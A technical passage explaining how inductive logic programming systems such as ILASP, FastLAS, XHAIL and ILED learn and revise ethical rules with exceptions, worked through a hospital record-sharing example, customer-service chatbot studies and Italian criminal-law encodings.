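To see that nothing shorter fits, start with case 1. Some rule in the hypothesis has to derive `wrong` when `share` is the only fact. The conditions that hold in that situation are `share`, `not consent` and `not emergency`, so the rule can use only these three. That leaves eight candidates:

| Body of the rule | Length | Acquittals it contradicts |
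|---|---|---|
| empty | 1 | 0, 2, 3 |
| `share` | 2 | 2, 3 |
| `not consent` | 2 | 0, 3 |
| `not emergency` | 2 | 0, 2 |
| `share, not consent` | 3 | 3 |
| `share, not emergency` | 3 | 2 |
| `not consent, not emergency` | 3 | 0 |
| `share, not consent, not emergency` | 4 | none |

Only the last candidate fits all four cases. Adding a second rule to a shorter candidate cannot make it fit, because every permitted rule has the head `wrong` and none can cancel a conclusion that another rule has derived.

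Without case 0, ILASP would return `wrong :- not consent, not emergency.` This rule has only three literals and gives the right verdict in the other three cases, but it also gives the verdict `wrong` when an employee has done nothing.

The final rule also covers situations that nobody judged. It permits sharing when there is both consent and an emergency, which seems reasonable. It forbids sharing when the record mentions neither, because case 1 gives the same facts. The hospital would have an opt-in policy with an exception for emergencies. Case 4, in the next section, contradicts this rule.

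### How ILASP searches

The first version, ILASP1, was slow on tasks with negative examples because it excluded unsuitable hypotheses one at a time. ILASP3 and ILASP4 use conflict-driven search, which excludes many hypotheses at once when they fail for the same reason. Law describes a cycle of four steps:

1. Hypothesis search: the solver Clingo finds the cheapest hypothesis that meets all the requirements collected so far. At the start there are none.
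2. Counterexample search: Clingo looks for an example that this hypothesis does not cover. If there is none, ILASP returns the hypothesis.
3. Conflict analysis: ILASP works out a requirement that every hypothesis must meet in order to cover that example, and that the current hypothesis does not meet. Law calls this a coverage constraint.
4. Constraint propagation: ILASP checks whether other examples impose the same requirement. This step is optional and helps only when examples carry penalties.

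A coverage constraint restricts which rules a hypothesis may contain. For example, it might require at least one rule from one list or forbid every rule on another. The constraint is not part of the learned program.

On the record-sharing task, the search could run like this:

| Round | Cheapest hypothesis | Case not covered | New requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty | 1 | at least one rule that applies when only `share` holds |
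| 2 | `wrong.` | 0 | no rule that applies when there are no facts |
| 3 | `wrong :- share.` | 2 | no rule that applies when `share` and `consent` hold |
| 4 | `wrong :- share, not consent.` | 3 | no rule that applies when `share` and `emergency` hold |
| 5 | `wrong :- share, not consent, not emergency.` | none | |

Each of the last three requirements forbids eight rules, along with every hypothesis that contains any of them. The solver could find the counterexamples in another order. If it found case 2 in the second round, it would next try `wrong :- not consent.`, but it would still finish with the same rule.

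This procedure finds a shortest solution because a coverage constraint never excludes a hypothesis that covers all the examples. In each round, the solver therefore picks a shortest hypothesis from a set that still contains every solution. If that hypothesis covers all the examples, no shorter solution exists. The search must end because there are finitely many hypotheses and each round excludes at least one.

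ILASP computes a new optimal hypothesis in every round instead of editing its previous answer. In the table, the old rule reappears with an extra condition, one exception at a time, because in this task that is the optimal way to fit the cases.

Some older ILP systems kept their earlier rules, taking one positive example at a time and adding rules until all the examples were covered. Law explains that this fails once rules can contain `not`, because a later rule can undo a correct verdict from an earlier one. Suppose a learner has `wrong :- share, not excused.` and then adds `excused :- share.` to account for an acquittal. The program no longer classifies case 1 as wrong.

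The main difference between ILASP3 and ILASP4 is in the third step. ILASP3 computes a requirement that a hypothesis meets if and only if it covers the example. ILASP3 therefore never has to analyse an example twice, but the requirement can be very large when a program may have many answer sets. ILASP4 computes a shorter requirement that is necessary but may not be sufficient, so it may have to return to the same example later.

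The shorter requirements usually save time overall. In one of Law's tests, the system had to learn how an agent may move around a grid and also invent a helper concept. ILASP3 took 1,092 seconds, and the two variants of ILASP4 took 15 and 12. ILASP2i, an earlier version with a simpler method, took only 2.6 seconds because the task was small and had no mistaken labels. Most ethical tasks published so far are also small, so ILASP4 would not necessarily be the fastest for them. *Efficient lifting of symmetry breaking constraints for complex combinatorial problems* (2022) reports that even ILASP4's less computationally demanding kinds of conflict analysis performed poorly on highly combinatorial instances.

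### Complexity and the move to FastLAS

ILASP can learn programs that brave learners cannot. Law and colleagues worked out how much computation this requires in the worst case, both for checking whether a given hypothesis solves a task and for deciding whether a task has any solution.

For brave learning, checking a hypothesis and deciding whether any solution exists are both NP-complete. Roughly, a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, but no known method always finds one quickly. For ILASP's task, checking a hypothesis is DP-complete. A DP problem combines showing that one thing exists with showing that another does not. ILASP's task has this form because positive examples require an answer set and negative examples require that there be none. Deciding whether any solution exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, because it involves finding whether some hypothesis has no answer set that violates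 the negative examples. Computer scientists believe the class Σ₂ᵖ is harder than NP.

Cautious learning, which requires the examples to hold in every answer set, falls into the same two complexity classes. ILASP is more general than cautious learning, but its worst-case complexity is the same.

A more immediate problem for a designer of ethical rules is the number of possible rules, because ILASP lists them all before it starts searching. Three yes-or-no facts give 27 rules for one verdict, but ten give 59,049 and twenty give about 3.5 billion. The designer can reduce these numbers by limiting how many conditions a rule may have, but this also limits how many exceptions the rule can have.

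Law, Russo and colleagues, in *FastLAS*, avoid listing the whole space by building candidate rules from the examples. For each atom that an example requires, FastLAS first writes the most specific rule that derives it. In the record-sharing task, only case 1 requires `wrong`, and its most specific rule is:

```
wrong :- share, not consent, not emergency.
```

FastLAS next looks for more general rules that could account for several examples at once. This step adds nothing here because there is only one rule to start from. FastLAS then shortens each candidate as far as the exclusions permit. The rule stays as it is, because removing `share` would make it apply to case 0, removing `not consent` would make it apply to case 2, and removing `not emergency` would make it apply to case 3. Finally, a solver chooses the best combination of candidates, but here it has only one candidate to consider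 instead of 27. If the task has any solution, the reduced list always contains a lowest-cost one, so FastLAS gives the same guarantee as ILASP on the tasks FastLAS accepts.

FastLAS can be much faster than ILASP3. On a task of splitting sentences into phrases, FastLAS took 0.9 seconds with 100 examples and ILASP3 took 210. With 500 examples, they took 4.5 and 1,051 seconds, with similar accuracy. On a second task, recognising from video data when two people meet, FastLAS worked with a space of more than 2⁴⁴ rules, but the researchers had to cut the space to 3,370 rules for ILASP3. FastLAS took half as long and scored 0.907 against ILASP3's 0.837 on F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and missed cases. The best rules FastLAS found were not in ILASP3's smaller space.

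In exchange, the original FastLAS accepts only tasks in which each example has exactly one answer set, the learned rules are not recursive, and the examples show the learned predicate directly. The record-sharing task meets these conditions. But if the background already contained `wrong :- share, not excused.` and the examples gave only verdicts about `wrong`, the original FastLAS could not learn what counts as `excused`, because no example would mention it.

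FastNonOPL, a later system that Law, Russo and colleagues present in *Scalable Non-observational Predicate Learning in ASP*, can learn rules for a predicate that the examples don't show directly. It works out all the ways in which that predicate could produce each verdict, then looks for rules that match at least one of these ways for each example. It also accepts background programs with several answer sets, but it still cannot learn recursive rules.

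A task with exceptions can also fail when moved from ILASP to FastLAS, because FastLAS uses a negated condition only if the designer declares it, for example with `#modeb(not consent).` Without the negated declarations, the record-sharing task has no solution once case 2 is included, because a rule without `not` that applies to `share` alone also applies when `consent` is added.

FastLAS also lets the designer score rules by something other than length. Law and colleagues argue that short rules can be dangerous in access control because they may grant too many requests. In an experiment on a project-management dataset, they instead used a score that favours broader coverage. The share of legitimate requests that the rules granted rose from 90.5% to 99.1%, while the share of granted requests that were legitimate fell from 95.1% to 91.7%. A designer of ethical rules must likewise decide whether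 it is worse to condemn too much or permit too much, and cannot settle this by preferring the shortest rule.

Some recent work applies these systems to decisions that resemble moral ones. *Bridging Deep Learning and Logic Programming for Explainability through ILP* (Dreossi, 2025) uses ILASP to learn how Italy's Court of Cassation reasons about street theft, which can count as aggravated theft or as robbery depending on factors such as violence. ILASP takes the relevant articles of the legal code as background knowledge and the court's decisions as examples.

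### Learning a company's code of conduct with XHAIL

In the 2019 customer-service study, *Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines*, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi used the older learner XHAIL. They wanted to help managers judge whether employees' replies to customers broke the company's code of conduct. Their main example is the irrelevant "environmentally friendly" slogan from the previous section, which they count as a breach of honesty.

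XHAIL received that reply and four invented ones with placeholder names:

| Reply | Sensitive slogan? | Relevant? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| `environmentallyFriendly` | yes | no | unethical |
| `xxx` | yes | no | unethical |
| `yyy` | yes | no | unethical |
| `zzz` | no | yes | not unethical |
| `eee` | no | yes | not unethical |

The mode declarations allowed `unethical` as the head. The body could state whether a reply was a sensitive slogan and whether it was relevant. XHAIL then worked in three phases.

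The first phase is abduction, which means reasoning from observations to facts that would explain them. XHAIL looks for instances of the permitted head that would account for the verdicts. Here the verdicts already use the predicate `unethical`, so the answer is simply the three condemned replies:

```
unethical(environmentallyFriendly).
unethical(xxx).
unethical(yyy).
```

The second phase is deduction. XHAIL turns each of these atoms into the head of a rule and adds every permitted condition that holds for that reply. For the slogan, the result is:

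```
unethical(environmentallyFriendly) :-
    sensitiveSlogan(environmentallyFriendly),
    not relevant(environmentallyFriendly).
```

The other two replies produce rules of the same form. Together, the three rules make up what XHAIL's users call the Kernel Set. When XHAIL replaces the names of the replies with a variable, all three become the same rule:

```
unethical(V) :- sensitiveSlogan(V), not relevant(V).
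```

FastLAS starts in a similar way, with the most specific rule for each required atom.

The third phase is induction, in which XHAIL deletes as many conditions and rules as it can while still getting every verdict right. It does this by giving the rule and each of its conditions a switch that a solver can turn on or off. With simplified names, the rewritten program is:

```
unethical(V) :- answer(V), rule_on, slogan_ok(V), relevance_ok(V).
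slogan_ok(V) :- answer(V), not slogan_on.
slogan_ok(V) :- slogan_on, sensitiveSlogan(V).
relevance_ok(V) :- answer(V), not relevance_on.
relevance_ok(V) :- answer(V), relevance_on, not relevant(V).
```

If the solver leaves `slogan_on` off, `slogan_ok` holds for every reply, which has the same effect as deleting the condition about slogans. Leaving `rule_on` off deletes the whole rule. The solver looks for the smallest set of switches that reproduces the verdicts. In the study it turned on all three, and XHAIL returned:

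```
unethical(V) :- sensitiveSlogan(V), not relevant(V), answer(V).
```

The last condition only states that V is a reply. Every condemned reply in the five cases is both a sensitive slogan and irrelevant, and every acceptable one is neither, so either condition alone would be enough. The cases therefore do not support Dyoub and colleagues' claim that this choice of switches is minimal. The rule with both conditions is still the most sensible, because a customer who asks about a product's environmental record should get an answer. To make both conditions necessary, the cases would have to include a relevant slogan that the judge accepted and a harmless irrelevant remark. Cases 0, 2 and 3 serve the same purpose in the record-sharing task.

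The study then added two more types of case. In one, an employee gives a client information about another client without checking that the first is authorised to have it. In the other, an employee tells a customer that a cheaper competitor uses substandard materials. The study counts this as unethical even if it is true, because running down competitors is unprofessional. From all three types together, XHAIL learned the slogan rule and these two:

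```
unethical(giveinfo(V1,V2)) :-
    context(competitor(V2)), badinfo(V1), info(V1), company(V2).

unethical(tell(V2,infoabout(V2))) :-
    not authorized(tell(V1,infoabout(V2))), client(V1), client(V2).
```

The confidentiality rule is a default, since telling is wrong unless the record shows an authorisation. Its published head seems to misprint `V1` as `V2`. As printed, the rule makes it unethical to tell clients about themselves whenever some client lacks authorisation to hear about them. The competitor rule has no exception. Besides the learned rules, the system could hold a hand-written one that makes a reply unethical unless the program can establish that the reply is correct.

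XHAIL took 1.671 seconds to learn the slogan rule on a dual-core laptop, including 0.055 seconds for induction. With three types of case, it took 9.391 seconds, including 8.809 seconds for induction. Induction took about 160 times as long for three rules as for one. Two measurements are too few to show how the time grows, but they fit Dyoub and colleagues' explanation that XHAIL scales poorly because it searches for a whole set of rules at once, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Abduction also becomes harder as examples accumulate.

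XHAIL has a further problem if cases keep arriving, because it has to relearn from the complete set each time. It builds the Kernel Set from all the positive examples together and keeps only the shortened rules. In the record-sharing task, with the negated conditions declared, deduction on case 1 would produce `wrong :- share, not consent, not emergency.` With only cases 0 and 1 to fit, induction would shorten this to `wrong :- share.` When case 2 arrived, XHAIL would need the condition `not consent` again, and would have to go back to case 1 and rebuild the longer rule to recover it. Dyoub and colleagues therefore planned to switch to ILED, which revises its existing rules instead.

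## Revising a rule when a new case contradicts it

After cases 0 to 3, the hospital had a rule that condemned employees for sharing a patient's record without consent, except in an emergency:

```
wrong :- share, not consent, not emergency.
```

Suppose another patient tells the hospital not to share her record. An employee shares it anyway in an emergency, and the judge calls this wrong. The new case, case 4, has the facts `share`, `emergency` and `refused`. The rule does not derive `wrong`, because its last condition fails in any emergency.

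The rule may need a clause about refusals. The judge may also have made a mistake, in which case somebody should correct the verdict and leave the rule alone. Or the judge may have reacted to a fact missing from the case description, such as who received the record. A learner has only the description and the verdict, so a person has to find out which explanation is right.

### Finding out why a case disagrees

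The designer can start by showing the judge the new case next to the most similar old one and asking how they differ. Here the closest is case 3, in which the judge acquitted an employee who shared a record in an emergency. If the judge points to the refusal, case 4 is a real exception to the emergency rule. (A system that weighs duties numerically might raise a bound instead.) If the judge takes back one of the verdicts after comparing the cases, that verdict was an error. If the judge says the employee in case 4 sent the record to the patient's boss, the designer needs a new predicate for that fact.

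Sometimes both verdicts stand because both come from people entitled to give them. Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-LAW*, encoded parts of the Italian Criminal Code in ASP and compared the program with past rulings. In 2022 a court in Bari held that neck pain is merely pain, so causing it is not the crime of personal injury. In 2008 the Court of Cassation, a higher court, had classified neck pain as an illness, which does make causing it an injury. Italian law has principles for choosing between conflicting rulings, but here they conflict too. The later ruling favours one answer and the higher court favours the other. The researchers kept both rulings and added a rule that flags the clash:

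```
contradiction("not illness", "illness", I) :-
    only_pain(I), illness(I).
```

They used the same flag when a court's ruling conflicted with the code. In one case, the facts met the code's definition of robbery, but the court had called the crime snatch theft. The flag leaves the choice to a person, whereas a learner that had to return a single rule would choose on grounds that may have nothing to do with law or ethics.

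### Putting a price on the new case

ILASP deals with doubtful verdicts through penalties. In the definition that Law, Russo and Broda (2018) give in *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples*, each example has a penalty, which is either a positive whole number or infinity. ILASP looks for the hypothesis H with the lowest score:

score(H) = |H| + the sum of the penalties of the examples that H does not cover.

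ILASP has to cover an example with an infinite penalty, since missing it would make the score infinite. Suppose the hospital is certain about cases 0 to 3 and leaves their penalties infinite, but has doubts about case 4. It permits `refused` as a condition and writes the penalty after an `@` sign:

```
#modeb(refused).
#pos(c4@3, {wrong}, {}, {share. emergency. refused.}).
```

No change to the existing rule can cover case 4. Adding conditions would only make the rule condemn less, and removing `not emergency` would make it condemn case 3. ILASP therefore needs a second clause, and the shortest one that works is `wrong :- refused.` It has two literals, so the length of the program rises from 4 to 6. The alternative is to keep the old rule and pay the penalty:

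| Penalty on case 4 | Score if ILASP ignores it | Score if ILASP covers it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 6 | keeps the old rule |
| 2 | 4 + 2 = 6 | 6 | tie |
| 3 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 6 | adds the clause |

From 3 upwards, ILASP adds the clause.

The penalty for ignoring a case is measured in literals, which is an odd unit for a moral judgment because the case's influence then depends on the length of the rules needed to fit it. For example, the new clause `wrong :- refused.` condemns something whenever a patient refuses, even if nobody shares the record. The hospital could fix this by adding a case with the facts `emergency` and `refused` and the verdict "not wrong". The shortest clause that fits is then `wrong :- share, refused.`, which brings the program to seven literals. A penalty of 3 on case 4 now only produces a tie between fitting that case and ignoring it. Case 4 has become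 easier to ignore because its correct description is one literal longer, even though nobody has changed their mind about it.

Giving every case a low penalty is worse. If all five cases, 0 to 4, have penalty 1, the empty hypothesis has the lowest score, 2, because it misses only the two condemned cases. With penalty 3 on each, ILASP returns `wrong :- refused.` alone and misses case 1, the ordinary breach of privacy that the rule was meant to cover. ILASP reliably returns both clauses only when the common penalty reaches 5. With few cases, a designer should reserve finite penalties for the verdicts that are in doubt.

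ILASP counts repeated cases separately. If three judges each submit case 4 with penalty 1, ignoring it carries a total penalty of 3, and ILASP adds the clause. This is reasonable if the judges decided independently, but three copies of one judge's mistake have the same effect. Law and colleagues also use unequal penalties on purpose when one kind of example is rare. Otherwise a learner might treat all the rare examples as errors, and in ethics those examples are often the exceptions.

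There is good evidence that penalties work when correct verdicts are plentiful. On two sets of artificial problems, one about graphs and one about preferences between journeys, Law and colleagues found that ILASP3 stayed well over 90% accurate even with 20% of the examples mislabelled. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) applies the method to learning reward machines, which specify when an artificial agent earns a reward. But a set of moral cases may contain only one case of a given kind. There are then no similar verdicts to check its verdict against, and the penalty reflects only how much the designer trusted the judge beforehand.

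### When nobody recorded the refusal

Now suppose the vocabulary has no `refused` predicate. Cases 3 and 4 then have the same facts, `share` and `emergency`, but opposite verdicts. Every program that the mode declarations allow here has exactly one answer set for a given set of facts, so it gives both cases the same verdict. If both cases have infinite penalties, ILASP reports that there is no solution.

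If case 4 has a finite penalty, ILASP returns the old rule, which still fails that case, with a score of 4 plus the penalty. This happens whether the penalty is 1 or 1,000. The designer can therefore test a case by giving it a very high penalty. If ILASP still does not cover it, the rule cannot fit that case in the present vocabulary alongside the cases that ILASP must cover, so either a fact is missing or one of the verdicts is wrong.

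The outcome is more worrying if the designer gives cases 3 and 4 the same finite penalty p, in the hope of treating them equally. ILASP has two main options:

| Rule | Case it misses | Score |
|---|---|---|
| `wrong :- share, not consent, not emergency.` | 4 | 4 + p |
| `wrong :- share, not consent.` | 3 | 3 + p |

ILASP always chooses the second row and drops the emergency exception, so employees may no longer share records to save a life unless the patient has consented. It chooses the shorter rule because the two verdicts have equal weight.

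Adding `refused` to the vocabulary solves this, but it also means reviewing the old cases. The file on case 3 doesn't mention a refusal because the old vocabulary had no way to record one. The program will now treat the patient in case 3 as not having refused, so somebody should check whether that is true. If the patient did refuse, the two cases are identical again and something else must explain why their verdicts differ.

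A new predicate also needs a better justification than that it lets the learner fit the verdicts. If case 4 was the only one that happened on a Monday, `wrong :- monday.` fits all the verdicts and is as short as `wrong :- refused.` The two rules therefore get the same score, but the judge's reasons can show which one is right.

### How ILED changes a rule without starting again

XHAIL was too slow for long streams of data, such as a record of people's movements on surveillance video, so Katzouris, Artikis and Paliouras built ILED (*Incremental Learning of Event Definitions with Inductive Logic Programming*, 2014). ILED receives examples in batches called windows and stores them in a database. If its current rules fit a new window, it leaves them unchanged. Otherwise it can add conditions to a rule, replace the rule with several narrower versions, or add a new rule. It never deletes a rule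 outright or removes a condition.

To do this, ILED keeps the long rules of each window's Kernel Set, which XHAIL would throw away after shortening them. It stores each long version in the short rule's support set. With the negated conditions declared, case 1 would give the record-sharing task this short rule and support rule:

```
wrong :- share.                                 % rule in use
wrong :- share, not consent, not emergency.     % support set
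```

When case 2 contradicts the short rule, ILED searches the support set for a condition that is false in case 2, finds `not consent`, and adds it to the rule. It adds `not emergency` for case 3 in the same way. ILED doesn't have to check case 1 again, because every condition in the support rule was true of case 1, and the rule still condemns it whichever of them is added. In a simple program like this one, people acquitted in earlier cases also stay acquitted, since adding conditions to a rule cannot make it condemn anyone new.

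If a rule correctly classifies a new case as unethical but no rule in its support set does, ILED adds a support rule from the new window to the set. The support set is thus a compressed record of the cases the rule has classified as unethical so far, and many similar cases can share one entry.

Case 4 is harder for ILED, because it requires a new rule, and a new rule might condemn people whom the judge has already acquitted. ILED has to check it against the stored cases, but Katzouris and colleagues prove that one pass is enough. Suppose ILED starts from the shortest rule that condemns case 4, the bare fact `wrong.` Case 0 rules this out, and adding `share`, `emergency` or `refused` would fix it. If ILED picks `refused`, it has finished, with the same clause as ILASP. If it picks `share`, it needs another condition for case 2, perhaps `not consent`, and then `refused` for case 3:

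```
wrong :- share, not consent, refused.
```

This clause has twice as many literals as ILASP's. It is better in one way, because it condemns nobody when the record stays private. But unlike ILASP's clause, it would not condemn sharing in an emergency if a patient had consented and later refused. ILED did not compare the two clauses on these grounds. Its clause resulted from an earlier choice, which looked as good as the alternative at the time, and from the cases that came later.

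### Five replies about health claims

In *Logic-based Machine Learning for Transparent Ethical Agents*, Dyoub, Costantini and colleagues (2020) used ILED to teach a customer-service chatbot that health claims need evidence. For example, telling a customer that a product is a healthy way to lose weight is unethical without a verified scientific certificate. A trainer typed in imagined conversations and judged the replies. The learner could use four conditions: that a reply makes a claim, makes no claim, has a verified certificate, or has none.

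ILED received five replies, one per window:

| Window | Makes a claim? | Verified certificate? | Verdict | Replies that the rule condemns afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | unethical | all replies |
| 2 | yes | no | unethical | all replies |
| 3 | no | yes | not unethical | replies without a certificate |
| 4 | yes | yes | not unethical | replies without a certificate |
| 5 | no | no | not unethical | replies that make a claim without a certificate |

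The first window gives a Kernel Set with one rule:

```
unethical(V) :- answer(V), claim(V), notverifiedcertificate(V).
```

ILED shortens the Kernel rule to `unethical(V) :- answer(V).`, which is enough to classify the only reply processed so far as unethical, and keeps the long version in the support set. The second window produces the same Kernel rule with a different variable name. The published example adds this copy to the support set, although the copy contains no new information.

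In the third window, the trainer accepts a reply that the rule condemns. To find a repair, ILED rewrites the rule temporarily. In simplified form, the working version is:

```
unethical(V) :- answer(V), not exception(V).
exception(V) :- use_claim, not claim(V).
exception(V) :- use_nocert, not notverifiedcertificate(V).
```

The `use` atoms are switches, as in XHAIL. Turning on `use_claim` excuses replies that make no claim, and turning on `use_nocert` excuses replies that have a certificate. The reply in window 3 makes no claim and has a certificate, so either switch would be enough. The published result corresponds to `use_nocert`. ILED then writes the chosen condition into the rule and discards the `exception` predicate. Window 5 forces it to add the other condition, which gives the final rule:

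```
unethical(V) :- answer(V), notverifiedcertificate(V), claim(V).
```

ILED has narrowed one rule by adding conditions to it, without creating a separate exception clause. The word `exception` appears in its working version but not in the program that the chatbot uses. A certificate works like an exception here only because the background knowledge defines `notverifiedcertificate` in terms of the absence of a certificate.

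Any order of the three acceptable replies would lead to the same final rule if the two unethical ones came first. Window 4 requires the condition about certificates, and window 5 requires the condition about claims. If ILED had chosen `claim` in window 3, it would have had to add the certificate condition in window 4. The intermediate rules would differ, however, and they matter if the chatbot is already in use. Between windows 1 and 3, the rule classifies every reply as unethical, so a chatbot that followed it could not answer anyone.

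The last revision also depends on how the trainer recorded window 5. In the background knowledge, `notverifiedcertificate` applies only to replies that make a claim:

```
notverifiedcertificate(X) :- not verifiedcertificate(X), claim(X).
```

The reply in window 5 makes no claim, so this rule would not derive `notverifiedcertificate` for it, but the trainer entered `notverifiedcertificate` as a fact. Without that fact, the rule from window 3 would have accepted the reply, and ILED would not have added the condition `claim`. The contradiction therefore came from how the case was encoded. The extra condition does no harm, but the same kind of inconsistency could lead ILED to add a harmful condition.

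The study shows that ILED can recover a known rule from five well-chosen cases. Dyoub and colleagues had written an equivalent rule by hand earlier in the paper, and they report no test on new replies. They mention ILASP only as a tool to try in future. The customer-service monitor gave no verdict on a reply when nothing made it unethical, so they added a hand-written rule that a reply is ethical unless the program can derive that it is unethical.

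### Relearning, revising or keeping the old rule

A designer can relearn all the rules, as XHAIL and ILASP do, or revise them in place, as ILED does. A designer can also put the old rules into the background knowledge, which the learner cannot change, and let it learn only exceptions.

| | What stays the same | Effect of case order | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relearning from all cases | verdicts that the learner must cover | at most a choice between equally good rules | a new search over all the cases |
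| Revising in place | old verdicts and old conditions | can change the length and content of the rules | at most one pass over old cases per revision |
| Learning only exceptions | the wording of the old rules | fixes the rules as they stood when someone froze them | a smaller search, but the old rules must allow for exceptions |

Revising rules can be much faster than relearning them. Katzouris and colleagues compared ILED with XHAIL on descriptions of people walking, meeting and fighting in surveillance videos. With windows of 50 examples, ILED took 23 seconds and XHAIL took 1,561. Both scored above 99% on precision and recall. On harder, artificial data, ILED took 34 seconds and XHAIL took almost six hours, but XHAIL's rules were better. They averaged 118 literals, compared with 138 for ILED, and 64% of the events detected with them were real, compared with 58% for ILED. ILED's rules became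 shorter and more accurate when it received more examples at a time, because the rules it learned early were then based on more evidence.

This speed is unnecessary for a few dozen moral cases, where ILED's weaknesses matter more. It assumes that all verdicts are correct and that no relevant knowledge is missing, but a contradicting case casts doubt on both assumptions. If it cannot fit a new window, it returns no solution. For the video experiment, the researchers chose a part of the dataset without labelling errors, so the results do not show how ILED handles mistaken verdicts. ILED also cannot learn a connection between facts in different windows. If Sara's positive COVID test were in one window and her trip to the gym in another, ILED could not learn that the test was the reason to refuse.

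ILED has trouble revising a rule even after someone finds an error in a verdict. Suppose the judge decides that the acquittal in case 3 was a mistake, and that employees should never share records without consent. Given the corrected verdict, ILASP would return `wrong :- share, not consent.` ILED could not remove `not emergency` from its rule. At best it would add a separate clause that makes sharing without consent wrong in emergencies, leaving an exception that no longer has any effect. Readers would have to work out that the new clause cancels the exception.

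Relearning has the opposite drawback, because it can change parts of a rule that nobody was discussing. The hospital that gave cases 3 and 4 equal penalties lost its emergency exception this way. A board that approved the old rule has to read the whole new program before approving it. Relearning may at least come to need less computation, since *An Unofficial FastLAS Tutorial* cites work from 2022 by Law, Broda and Russo on learning incrementally from streamed data.

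Some rules are not the learner's to rewrite. A designer can put an approved rule into the background knowledge with an opening for exceptions:

```
wrong :- share, not exception.
```

If `exception` is the only permitted head, cases 0 to 3 lead ILASP to learn two clauses:

```
exception :- consent.
exception :- emergency.
```

The approved rule must include the condition `not exception` from the start. If the background contained `wrong :- share.` instead, the program would derive `wrong` for the employee in case 2 no matter what rules were added. Earlier cases judged wrong must also stay in the learning task. Without case 1, the shortest solution would be the fact `exception.`, which excuses everyone, so the approved rule would remain unchanged but never derive `wrong`. If the new clauses were also frozen, the learner would need another clause or an exception to the exception in case 4,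 because `exception :- emergency.` is too broad.

In *Abnormal Predicates*, Khan and Belle take a similar approach to learning defaults, introducing a predicate, `abnormal`, that covers all the exceptions to a rule. The law often already separates rules from exceptions. In *Automated inference of rules with exception from past legal cases using ASP*, Athakravi, Satoh and colleagues (2015) infer general rules and exceptions from past cases. They observe that a case can reveal a situation that the written rules did not consider, and that a later case can reveal an exception to that one.

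Dovier and colleagues encoded the articles of the Italian code by hand instead of learning them, because the articles are immutable and need precise definitions. When a known case left their program without an answer set, they manually added a condition such as `not exception(...)` to the rule that was too strict. They then used ILASP to learn further rules from judgments, and marked each learned rule so that users can see whether a conclusion rests on the code or on earlier rulings, which in Italy are only suggestions. A hospital could similarly mark learned exceptions until its board had approved them.

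In their tests, limiting the possible rules also made learning much faster. For the articles on beatings and personal injury, ILASP took about nine minutes when mode declarations produced 93,996 possible rules, and a quarter of a second when the researchers listed 21 candidate rules themselves. But with the shorter list, ILASP could only choose among rules that the researchers had already thought of.

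### Revising norms from use cases

*Normative Design using Inductive Learning* (Corapi, Russo, De Vos, Padget and Satoh, 2011) describes how a designer can revise rules before a real case goes wrong. The rules form a normative framework, which sets out what the agents in a shared system may and must do, and are written as an answer set program. The designer writes use cases, each consisting of a sequence of events and the state that should result. If the program produces a different state, a learner built in ASP proposes new rules or changes to the existing ones. The designer considers the proposals, adds further use cases if necessary, and repeats the process.

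In their example, agents share files. An agent normally has to share a file before it downloads another, but VIP agents may download without restriction. A designer who had forgotten the VIPs could write a use case in which a VIP downloads two files in a row without committing a violation. If this counts as a violation under the current rules, the learner has to revise them.

Katzouris and colleagues describe how this kind of revision works in general. A learner produces instructions, which the system translates into edits that can add or remove conditions in the program. After the judge withdrew the acquittal in case 3, for example, such a system could delete `not emergency` from the hospital's rule. It searches for the smallest change to the existing program, while ILASP searches for the shortest program regardless of what was there before. A hospital whose staff have already learned the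 old policy may well prefer a small change.

Because a use case is a sequence, it can also include the order of events, which the record-sharing cases leave out. The facts of case 4 do not show whether the patient refused before the employee shared her record or only when she heard about it afterwards. Most people would blame the employee much more if the patient had refused beforehand. In a use case, the designer has to put the two events in order and can require a different outcome for each order.

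The method still depends on the designer to notice how a proposed rule would affect other cases. Both `wrong :- refused.` and `wrong :- share, refused.` would repair case 4, and without examples of other refusals, the learner would have no basis for choosing the longer rule. The designer can rule out the shorter one by adding a use case in which a patient refuses, nobody shares the record, and no violation follows.

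## Choosing the form in which exceptions are written

After case 4, the shortest program for the hospital had six literals: the original rule with its two negated conditions, and the clause `wrong :- refused.` The hospital could also write its policy in layers:

```
wrong :- share, not excused.
excused :- consent.
excused :- emergency, not refused.
```

Sharing a record is wrong unless something excuses it. Consent is an excuse, and so is an emergency if the patient has not refused. This version has eight literals and also fits all five cases. In it, refusal limits the emergency exception, which is how the judge would have explained case 4.

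ILASP returns the flat version because it is shorter, unless the hypothesis space excludes it. A designer can exclude it by fixing the first rule and letting ILASP learn only clauses for `excused`. ILASP then learns the clauses for consent and emergencies, as it did from cases 0 to 3, and must add `not refused` to the emergency clause because of case 4.

### Four ways to write the same policy

Writing the exceptions as negated conditions inside the rule lets a reader see everything on one line, and a learner needs no extra predicate. However, the conditions must be repeated in every rule that shares them. If the hospital also forbids other acts, such as photographing patients, with the same exceptions, the flat version needs four literals for each act and two for refusals, while the layered version needs three for each act and five for the excuses. The layered version is therefore shorter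 when there are four or more acts. It is also easier to maintain, because a change to an excuse affects only one clause. But it requires the acts to have the same excuses, and an emergency may justify sharing a patient's record without justifying a photograph.

A third option is to let rules conflict and rank them:

```
r1: share     => wrong
r2: consent   => -wrong
r3: emergency => -wrong
r4: refused   => wrong
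r2 > r1,  r3 > r1,  r4 > r3
```

The arrow `=>` marks a rule that a stronger conflicting rule can defeat. Here r1 doesn't need a condition that allows for exceptions, as it does in the layered version, so the hospital can add exceptions to a rule even if its author never planned for any. A partial ranking can also leave a case undecided. If a patient consented last year and has now refused, the flat version forbids sharing the record, the layered version permits it, and the ranked rules give no verdict because nobody has ranked r2 against r4. Giving no verdict seems the best of the three results, since no judge has decided such a case.

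Weak constraints, the fourth form, rank outcomes instead of rules. Here the program describes the employee's choice:

```
share :- not withhold.
withhold :- not share.
:~ share, refused.       [1@3]
:~ withhold, emergency.  [1@2]
:~ share, not consent.   [1@1]
```

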